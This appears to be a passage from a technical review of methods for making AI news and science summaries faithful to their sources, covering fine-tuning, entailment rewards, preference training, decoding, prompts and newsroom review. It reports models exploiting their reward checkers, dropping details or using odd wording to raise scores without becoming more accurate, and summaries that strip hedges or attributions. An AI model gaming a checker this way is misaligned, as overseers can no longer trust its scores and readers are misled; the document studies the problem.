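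Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, applied a similar idea to large language models. They had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarise news articles and chat conversations, then had GPT-4o mark any words inconsistent with the source. GPT-4o marked errors in 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's CNN/DailyMail summaries and 25% of its XSum summaries. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 64% and 70%.

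They compared three ways of using the marks. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to a marked word,

- **gradient ascent** adds log *p* to the loss, so the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches zero
- **unlikelihood training** adds −log(1 − *p*), which is large when *p* is near one and almost zero when *p* is small
- **task vector negation** fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and one on faulty ones, then adds the first change in weights to the original model and subtracts the second.

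Gradient ascent helped only when Huang and colleagues gave it very little weight, and with more weight it could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text. This may be because gradient ascent keeps suppressing words that the model would already hardly ever write. Cutting *p* from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers log *p* by 4.6, while the same cut changes the loss in unlikelihood training by only 0.01.

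The gains were small. For Llama 3.1 8B on chat conversations, GPT-4o's faithfulness rating rose from a baseline of 4.58 out of 5 to 4.64 with gradient ascent, 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with task vector negation. Huang and colleagues had already filtered the baseline's training data, keeping only summaries without marked errors. GPT-4o both marked the errors and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. Scores from AlignScore, an entailment-based checker, also rose, from 0.900 to at most 0.928. Huang and colleagues report no human ratings and no measure of informativeness or copying.

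Marking individual words as errors seems to matter in unlikelihood training. An older version penalised every word of a faulty summary, including the correct ones. In *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries* (Dong, Xie and colleagues, 2023), raters judged that version's CNN/DailyMail summaries less faithful than those from ordinary PEGASUS in 30% of cases and more faithful in 15%.

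Marking faulty words works better for some subtle errors than for others. GPT-4o could mark "cuts" in summary (b) or "Dr Lee" in (c), and training would make those words less likely, but summary (a) has no faulty word to mark.

### Rewarding entailment

Roit and colleagues also used their entailment checker as the reward in reinforcement learning, scoring each summary once the model had finished it. Written for a whole summary *y* of an article *x*, the reward is

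*R* = (1 − α) log P(*x* entails *y*) + α log [*p*₀(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)]

where *p* is the model in training and *p*₀ is the model before this training. The second part penalises summaries that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Without it, the model could drift towards text that pleases the checker but is useless as a summary.

They trained one model with α = 0.2, which kept it close to the original, and one with α = 0.1. Three raters judged summaries of 100 XSum articles. The last two columns cover the whole test set:

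| T5, 11B | Faithful | Covers main information | Concise | Length in tokens | Words also in article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Filtered data | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

The stronger reward doubled the share of faithful summaries, and raters also found that more of them covered the main information. This is the largest gain by human judgement in this section. However, people accepted only 56.6% of these summaries, although the checker that supplied the reward passed 94.7%. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as calling a man the Irish ambassador when the article did not give his job. The checker had accepted most of these, so removing them would not have raised the reward.

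An entailment reward encourages copying, because an article entails its own sentences and a model can earn a near-maximum reward by repeating one. Dreyer and colleagues found that people also judge summaries to be more faithful when they copy more, so a rise in faithfulness is hard to interpret without a measure of copying.

Roit and colleagues measured copying. With the stronger reward, the share of summary words that also occur in the article rose by six points, and a measure of the average length of copied stretches rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The model was still rewording heavily, so copying is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Leaving out details probably explains more, since the summaries became 18% shorter. A much smaller T5, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries too much, to about half the length of the references.

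Choosing summaries by a checker's score can also favour odd wording. Cao and Wang had BART write several candidate summaries of each article and chose the one that FactCC scored highest. On XSum, the average FactCC score rose from 23.9 to 38.5, while another checker's score fell slightly. They report that the method picked summaries with peculiar words that raised the FactCC score "without improving factuality". However, their raters found these summaries more faithful than the ordinary ones in 23.7% of cases and less faithful in 4.7%. The summaries were also less informative in 12.3% of cases and more informative in 3.3%.

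To see what the reward changes, Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the checker's verdict on a summary flipped during training, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, one summary first said that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter", and later said only that they had been arrested. The later claim is weaker, so the entailment test does not count the omission as an error.

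In a less reassuring example, an early summary reported that Afghan forces had repelled a Taliban advance, "officials say". The later version described the forces as "battling" the Taliban and did not mention officials. The new verb makes the claim safer, but without the attribution, the officials' account is presented as fact. Roit and colleagues class this change as rephrasing, and the checker passed the later version.

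### Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of summaries, one better than the other. The most common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

*L* = −log σ(β [*f*(*y*₊) − *f*(*y*₋)])

where *y*₊ is the better summary, *y*₋ the worse one, and *f* the log-probability of a summary under the model, measured relative to the model before training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the model reacts. The loss falls as the better summary gains probability relative to the worse one.

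The results of preference training depend on how the better summary in each pair is chosen. Developers often ask people which summary they prefer overall, but people may choose one for its style or detail rather than its faithfulness. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) therefore uses no human raters. It treats a summary from beam search as more faithful than one from another decoding method, which is true on average but not for every pair.

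Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used checkers to label the pairs. For each article, they took two nearly identical summaries, such as the two most probable results of a beam search. They scored both summaries with SummaC and a measure of similarity to the source, and kept the pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs.

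The table shows results on XSum. The last column gives how often GPT-4o mini preferred the new summary to the old one for overall quality:

| Model | AlignScore before | After | ROUGE-L before | After | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 59.7 | 75.8 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 42.0% |
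| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 82.5 | 83.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 39.0% |

The old models gained a lot and the newer ones very little. For the two newest, GPT-4o mini rated the original summaries above the new ones in about six cases out of ten. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the new summaries leaving out some detail to reduce the risk of error. For these models, a gain of one to three points may not be worth the lost detail.

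The gains may also be smaller than they look. AlignScore and SummaC are both based on entailment, so a model trained to score well on one will tend to score well on the other. Ye and colleagues report no human ratings of faithfulness and no measure of copying.

They also tested training on people's overall preferences, using summaries of Reddit posts. AlignScore fell for all three models, from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART but only from 91.4 to 90.2 for Llama. This supports the view that training on general preferences does not protect faithfulness, though it does not show whether such training removes hedges.

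Pairs of nearly identical summaries would be ideal for teaching a model to keep a hedge, because the two could differ only in "a study suggests". But the checkers determine which summary is labelled as better. If SummaC scores the two equally, the model learns nothing about hedging from the pair, and if it scores the unhedged summary (a) higher, the model learns to drop the hedge. A checker for certainty could supply better labels, but Ye and colleagues did not try one. Their error analysis has categories for nouns, predicates and quantities, but not for certainty or attribution.

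The method remains in use for small language models. *TrueBrief* (2026) trains them to prefer responses without unsupported content to responses that contain it.

### Constraining the choice of words

Decoding methods leave the trained model alone and change how it picks each word. King and colleagues designed PINOCCHIO, a version of beam search that blocks words the source probably does not support. It allows a word if at least one of eight checks succeeds. The checks fall into three groups:

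- The model is confident about its next word, as measured by low entropy.
- The model is paying attention to parts of the source that resemble the word.
- The word is very common, so it is unlikely to be an invented fact.

If none of the most likely words passes, the program deletes the last word and tries a different one. If it has to backtrack too often, or the model's uncertainty stays very high, it produces no summary.

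On XSum, annotators rated 42.2% of PINOCCHIO's summaries fully consistent with the source, up from 28.7% for BART. Average fluency fell from 4.79 to 4.65 out of 5. The larger drawback was that PINOCCHIO produced only 211 summaries, compared with BART's 282. The number of fully consistent summaries rose only from about 81 to 89, so much of the improvement may come from withholding bad summaries. The number rose more on the scientific descriptions, from about 56 to 82.

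PINOCCHIO would do little to prevent the errors in the coffee summaries. Its exemption for common words lets the model write "is" where the source has "may be", and its check on attention could let a wrong attribution through because "Dr Lee" appears in the source. When King and colleagues examined 20 faulty scientific descriptions, about a fifth contained a bad paraphrase or left out information in a way that changed the meaning. In one, something with "a long history of being used" for a purpose became "the model of choice" for it. They also found that settings chosen for BART did not transfer directly to PEGASUS.

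van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, intervene only when the model is uncertain. They suspected that an unsure model falls back on words that are common in its training data. Their method scores each candidate word *y* as

score(*y*) = log *p*(*y* | earlier words, article) − λ · 𝟙[*H* ≥ τ] · log *p*(*y* | earlier words)

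The first term is the usual score. The last term uses a separate language model that does not see the article. *H* is the entropy of the summariser's prediction, and 𝟙[*H* ≥ τ] is 1 when the entropy is at or above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. At or above the threshold, a word scores lower the more likely it is without the article. If λ is also 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the article, which measures how much the article raises the word's probability.

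Suppose a summariser has written "a study" and gives "shows" a probability of 0.5 and "suggests" 0.4 as the next word. Ordinary decoding picks "shows". Without the source article, the probabilities would be 0.4 and 0.2. With λ = 1 and the switch on, "shows" scores log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 and "suggests" scores log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, so the decoder picks "suggests" and keeps the hedge.

In practice the switch would stay off in this example. The best threshold in the experiments was about 3.6, roughly the entropy of a choice among 36 equally likely words. If one other word had all the remaining probability here, the entropy would be only 0.94. The method targets points where the model is highly uncertain about which name or fact to write, rather than choices between two verbs.

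The effect was tiny even for names and facts. With BART on XSum, one factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227, and ROUGE-L did not change. Van der Poel and colleagues ran no human evaluation. Dong and colleagues later subtracted the probability that a word gets when the most relevant parts of the article are masked, and combined this with a specially trained decoder. With PEGASUS, all five of their factuality measures rose on CNN/DailyMail, while ROUGE-L fell by 0.5 points; on XSum, four of the five rose, while ROUGE-L fell by 1.8 points.

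These decoding methods need a model's word probabilities, and PINOCCHIO also needs its attention weights. Companies that sell access to their models seldom provide this data in full. Avoiding random sampling is a simpler option for open models. In Ye and colleagues' tests on XSum, Llama 3.2 had an AlignScore of 86.1 with beam search, 83.6 with greedy decoding and about 67 with random sampling. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding changed the certainty of claims more often than sampling did. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a setting that improves a checker's score could still make dropped hedges more common.

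## Reducing errors through prompts, checks and edits

Most newsrooms and readers use models they cannot retrain. They can still change the prompt, compare the summary with the article and correct any errors.

### Instructions to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested whether short instructions would stop models from changing the certainty of scientific findings. They added three sentences, one after another, to the prompts for paraphrasing a finding and for rewriting it as news:

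1. "Preserve semantics of the original text."
2. "Do not hallucinate."
3. "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

The table gives averages for the five models in the main experiments. "Raised per lowered" is the number of times the models raised certainty for each time they lowered it.

| Added instructions | Paraphrases: certainty changed | Raised per lowered | News: certainty changed | Raised per lowered |
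|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 1.4 | 64.3% | 1.6 |
| General ones only | 42.8% | 1.4 | 47.3% | 1.9 |
| All three | 40.1% | 1.0 | 41.9% | About 1 or lower |

Most of the fall in the total came from the general instructions, which don't mention certainty. The instruction about certainty lowered the total only a little further, but it removed most of the bias towards more certain wording.

A model can stop favouring overstatement or understatement and still get the certainty of many findings wrong. Suppose 100 findings are rewritten as news. Without extra instructions, about 40 sound more certain than the source and about 25 sound less certain. With all three instructions, 42 still change. If 21 of these sound more certain and 21 less, the ratio between the two groups is exactly 1. An editor who looked only at the average would see no problem, but readers would still get the wrong degree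 of certainty for all 42 findings.

Some of the remaining changes are probably noise from the judge. Others may come from the paraphrasing prompt's instruction to avoid copying phrases, which a newsroom could leave out. Belem and colleagues always added the sentence about certainty last, so their experiment doesn't show what that sentence would do alone.

Longer instructions can list what to avoid. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, includes a "guarded" prompt that instructs the model to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The benchmark measures separately whether a model keeps a statement and whether it keeps the statement's level of uncertainty. Tests of news prompts need to measure these separately too, because otherwise a prompt could seem to protect hedges when it only makes the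 model leave out uncertain claims.

### Asking for accuracy

A general request for accuracy can make summaries less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts in their study of overly broad conclusions. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". The accuracy prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

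The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, such as a result stated in the present tense. Only 20 of the abstracts contained one themselves.

| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3, 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
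| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3), but the effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions nearly doubled, GPT-4 Turbo's rose by only six, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall, although LLaMA did better with it and DeepSeek did worse.

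Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this, and it fits poorly with Belem and colleagues' finding that adding "Do not hallucinate" to a prompt did not make certainty distortion worse.

The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. A model prompted to avoid inaccuracies may check names and numbers without treating a change from "lowered" to "lowers" as an error. Belem and colleagues' last instruction, by contrast, named the feature they measured.

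Length could also matter. Belem and colleagues' models rewrote single sentences, while Peters and Chin-Yee counted a whole summary as generalised if it contained even one broad conclusion. If the accuracy prompt led models to write more, or to add a closing sentence about what a study means, more summaries would be counted as generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee did not control for length. The studies also used different models, apart from LLaMA 3.3, so nobody knows how the 2026 models would respond to the accuracy prompt.

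Together, the results support instructions that name the feature to preserve. For news, such a prompt might read: "Name who made each claim, keep words such as 'may' and 'allegedly', and do not turn a link into a cause." Neither study tested instructions about speakers or causes. The nearest evidence on causes comes from Okumura's experiment with business advice, where a reminder about causal relationships made most of the models' answers cautious.

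Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. That would suit summaries of research, but it wouldn't help with a sentence such as "the minister could resign".

### Temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee also advise setting the temperature to 0 when the stakes are high. They found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 contained one, about 19% would at 0.

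Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty, most clearly with LLaMA 3.3. A newsroom that wants to protect both hedges and limits of scope would therefore have to test the temperature setting with its own model and articles. Temperature 0 makes the test easier to repeat because the output varies less. Many chat apps don't let users change the temperature.

### Splitting a summary into claims

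Another approach is to correct the summary after the model writes it. A program splits the summary into claims, tests each one against the source, and rewrites or deletes those that fail.

Splitting a summary into separate claims can itself hide an error. If the program reduces "A study suggests that coffee drinkers get less gout" to "Coffee drinkers get less gout", the test can no longer show whether the summary kept the hedge, so each claim has to keep its speaker, hedge and limits.

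Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, built a system of this kind from three models:

1. Qwen-Plus lists up to ten claims from the summary, with particular attention to names, dates, numbers, events, places and organisations.
2. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the article, the openings of up to three Wikipedia articles and up to five web search results.
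3. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.
4. If the average of the two ratings is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus writes a correction and changes only the words concerned.

The system repeats this up to three times, until no claim is above the threshold. It scores a summary by its worst claim, so an average across claims can't hide an error as it can in SummaC. But it averages the two models' ratings of each claim. If one model rates the contradiction in "Coffee is protective, said Dr Lee" at 0.9 and the other at 0.05, the average is 0.475, which is below the threshold, so the wrong speaker isn't corrected.

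Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, of which 43 were faithful and 57 contained a small deliberate error, such as a changed name, date or quantity. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. It stayed at 99 for the faithful summaries, which matters because a checker that raises many false alarms could damage good summaries. For the faulty ones, it rose only from 67 to 69.

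The gain was small because the system edited very few summaries. A separate entailment model compared the faulty summaries with the correct versions, and the average score rose from 21 to 25, about the gain from fully repairing two or three of the 57. When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3, the system made no edits and so corrected no errors, yet they present this as evidence that the method is robust.

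They also report that their system scored 22 points higher than an older correction method that searches the web. The older method's score came from another paper and was 21 points below the score for the unedited summaries, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the new system repairs errors.

Human raters saw a larger improvement. Three raters with training in journalism or related fields scored 50 examples for factual reliability, giving the corrected summaries 4.08 out of 5 and the originals 3.72. This gain is hard to reconcile with so few edits. If the raters gave identical summaries identical scores, at least five of the 50 must have been edited, even if each rose from the lowest possible score to the highest.

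Outside evidence could make the errors in the coffee summaries harder to catch. A website that calls coffee protective might lead the system to accept summary (b), "Drinking coffee cuts the risk of gout by 12%, a study suggests", although the article doesn't support it. A search might also confirm that the study took place in Denmark, and the system would then accept summary (d). The 2,000 characters of evidence are only a little over 300 words, so they would leave out a caveat near the end of an article. A test of faithfulness should use the whole article, and a separate test should use outside sources to check whether the article is right.

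### Repairing the coffee summaries

A repair has to fit the space available. The table shows repairs of summaries (a) to (c) that use no more words than the originals:

| Faulty summary | Repaired summary | Words, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Adults who drank three or more cups of coffee a day were 12% less likely to develop gout. | A study suggests adults who drank three or more daily coffees were 12% less likely to develop gout. | 18, 18 |
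| (b) Drinking coffee cuts the risk of gout by 12%, a study suggests. | Heavy coffee drinkers were less likely to develop gout, a study suggests. | 12, 12 |
| (c) Coffee is protective, said Dr Lee. | National Coffee Board calls coffee protective. | 6, 6 |

Repairing (a) means restoring the hedge "a study suggests", which would put the sentence three words over the limit. Shortening "cups of coffee a day" to "daily coffees" would save those three words. A system like Xie and Ni's, which must leave all other words unchanged, could restore the hedge only by exceeding the limit.

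Changing only "cuts" to "may cut" in (b) would still leave the claim one step above the source on the claim strength scale, so the repair describes the people in the study instead. It also drops the 12%, which would need the number of cups beside it. "Heavy" is a loose substitute for "three or more cups", and a strict editor might object to it.

Deleting "said Dr Lee" from (c) would make the error worse, because the summary would state the Board's claim as fact. Replacing only the name would take eight words, so the repair also changes the verb. The new version is faithful, but it reports only the view of an organisation that may have an interest in coffee. An editor with room for six words might choose a different claim, such as "Coffee drinkers may get less gout".

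### Choosing sentences from several summaries

A program can request several summaries and keep the best parts instead of repairing a single one. Belem and colleagues suggest a version of this for hedges, in which a checker rejects rewrites that change the source's certainty.

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, had a model write several summaries of the same text, then split them into sentences and selected a fixed number. Each sentence *i* gets a score *u*ᵢ, which combines how well it covers the source and how well a checker thinks the source supports it. *R*ᵢⱼ measures how much sentences *i* and *j* repeat each other. In its basic form, the program looks for the set with the highest value of

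Σᵢ *u*ᵢ − α Σᵢ<ⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ

where the sums cover only the selected sentences and α sets the penalty for repetition. It then puts the sentences in the order of the matching passages in the source.

Suppose the program can select two of these three sentences:

- summary (a), with a score of 0.9
- the repaired version of (a), with a score of 0.8
- "Diet may explain the association, said Dr Lee", with a score of 0.6

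Suppose the two versions of (a) overlap by 0.9, every other pair overlaps by 0.1, and α is 1. Summary (a) and the sentence about diet score 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.4. The repaired version and the sentence about diet score 1.3, and the two versions of (a) score 0.8. The program therefore keeps Dr Lee's caveat but chooses the finding without its hedge. If a checker lowered the score of (a) to 0.7 for the missing hedge, the program would choose the repaired version instead.

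The main results come from a variant that measures repetition across the whole set at once. The table compares it with the same models' ordinary summaries. The first two columns of scores come from checkers. PRIMERA is a model for summarising several documents together.

| Model and dataset | AlignScore | MiniCheck | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 91.6 → 94.6 | 95.0 → 97.7 | 30.7 → 26.2 |
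| Llama 3, 8B, CNN/DailyMail | 75.1 → 79.6 | 76.0 → 87.6 | 24.2 → 16.4 |
| PRIMERA, Multi-News | 53.3 → 71.3 | 63.1 → 85.4 | 22.2 → 19.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B, Multi-News | 59.0 → 72.6 | 60.5 → 83.2 | 18.2 → 15.9 |

The gains were largest on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the program selects sentences using scores related to those used in the test, so part of the improvement may only reflect agreement between the two sets of scores.

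The human evaluation doesn't have that problem. In 100 comparisons on CNN/DailyMail, annotators preferred the selected summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. They also rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the source (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5). But the ratings differed most on conciseness (4.22 against 3.33), so brevity may explain much of the preference. Only one annotator judged each comparison, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

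The method can't restore a caveat that none of the candidate summaries contains. It can also place a sentence containing "she said" after a sentence from another summary about a different woman, which attributes the statement to the wrong person, and Wang and colleagues don't rewrite the combined summary afterwards. Writing and scoring several summaries also takes more computation than writing one.

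The limit does make hedges easier to keep, though, because it applies to sentences rather than words. Keeping "a study suggests" uses none of the budget, whereas under a word limit it would again leave less room for other content.

### Review in newsrooms

Publishers can also have journalists check summaries. When the BBC announced a public trial of AI-assisted "At a glance" summaries in 2025, it said that journalists would use a single approved prompt, then review and edit the result before publication. Publishers can test a fixed prompt once and use it for every article. During the review, a journalist with access to the full story can restore a dropped hedge or missing attribution.

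Bloomberg described its process less specifically. When it introduced AI summaries in January 2025, it said that its subject matter experts evaluate them to refine the model continuously, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Such feedback may improve later summaries, but it does not mean that someone approves each one before publication.

By late March 2025, Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of that year's AI summaries, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). In one case, the article correctly reported that Donald Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Other corrected summaries contained wrong figures or attributions.

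According to the news aggregator Best of AI, Bloomberg says 99% of its AI summaries meet its editorial standards. That is consistent with the 36 corrections if Bloomberg published at least 3,600 summaries in the period. But corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed and considered serious enough to fix. A missing "may" is easier to overlook than a wrong date, especially for someone who has just read the article. An editor could reduce that risk by noting who makes each claim in the summary, and how certain it sounds, before reading the article.
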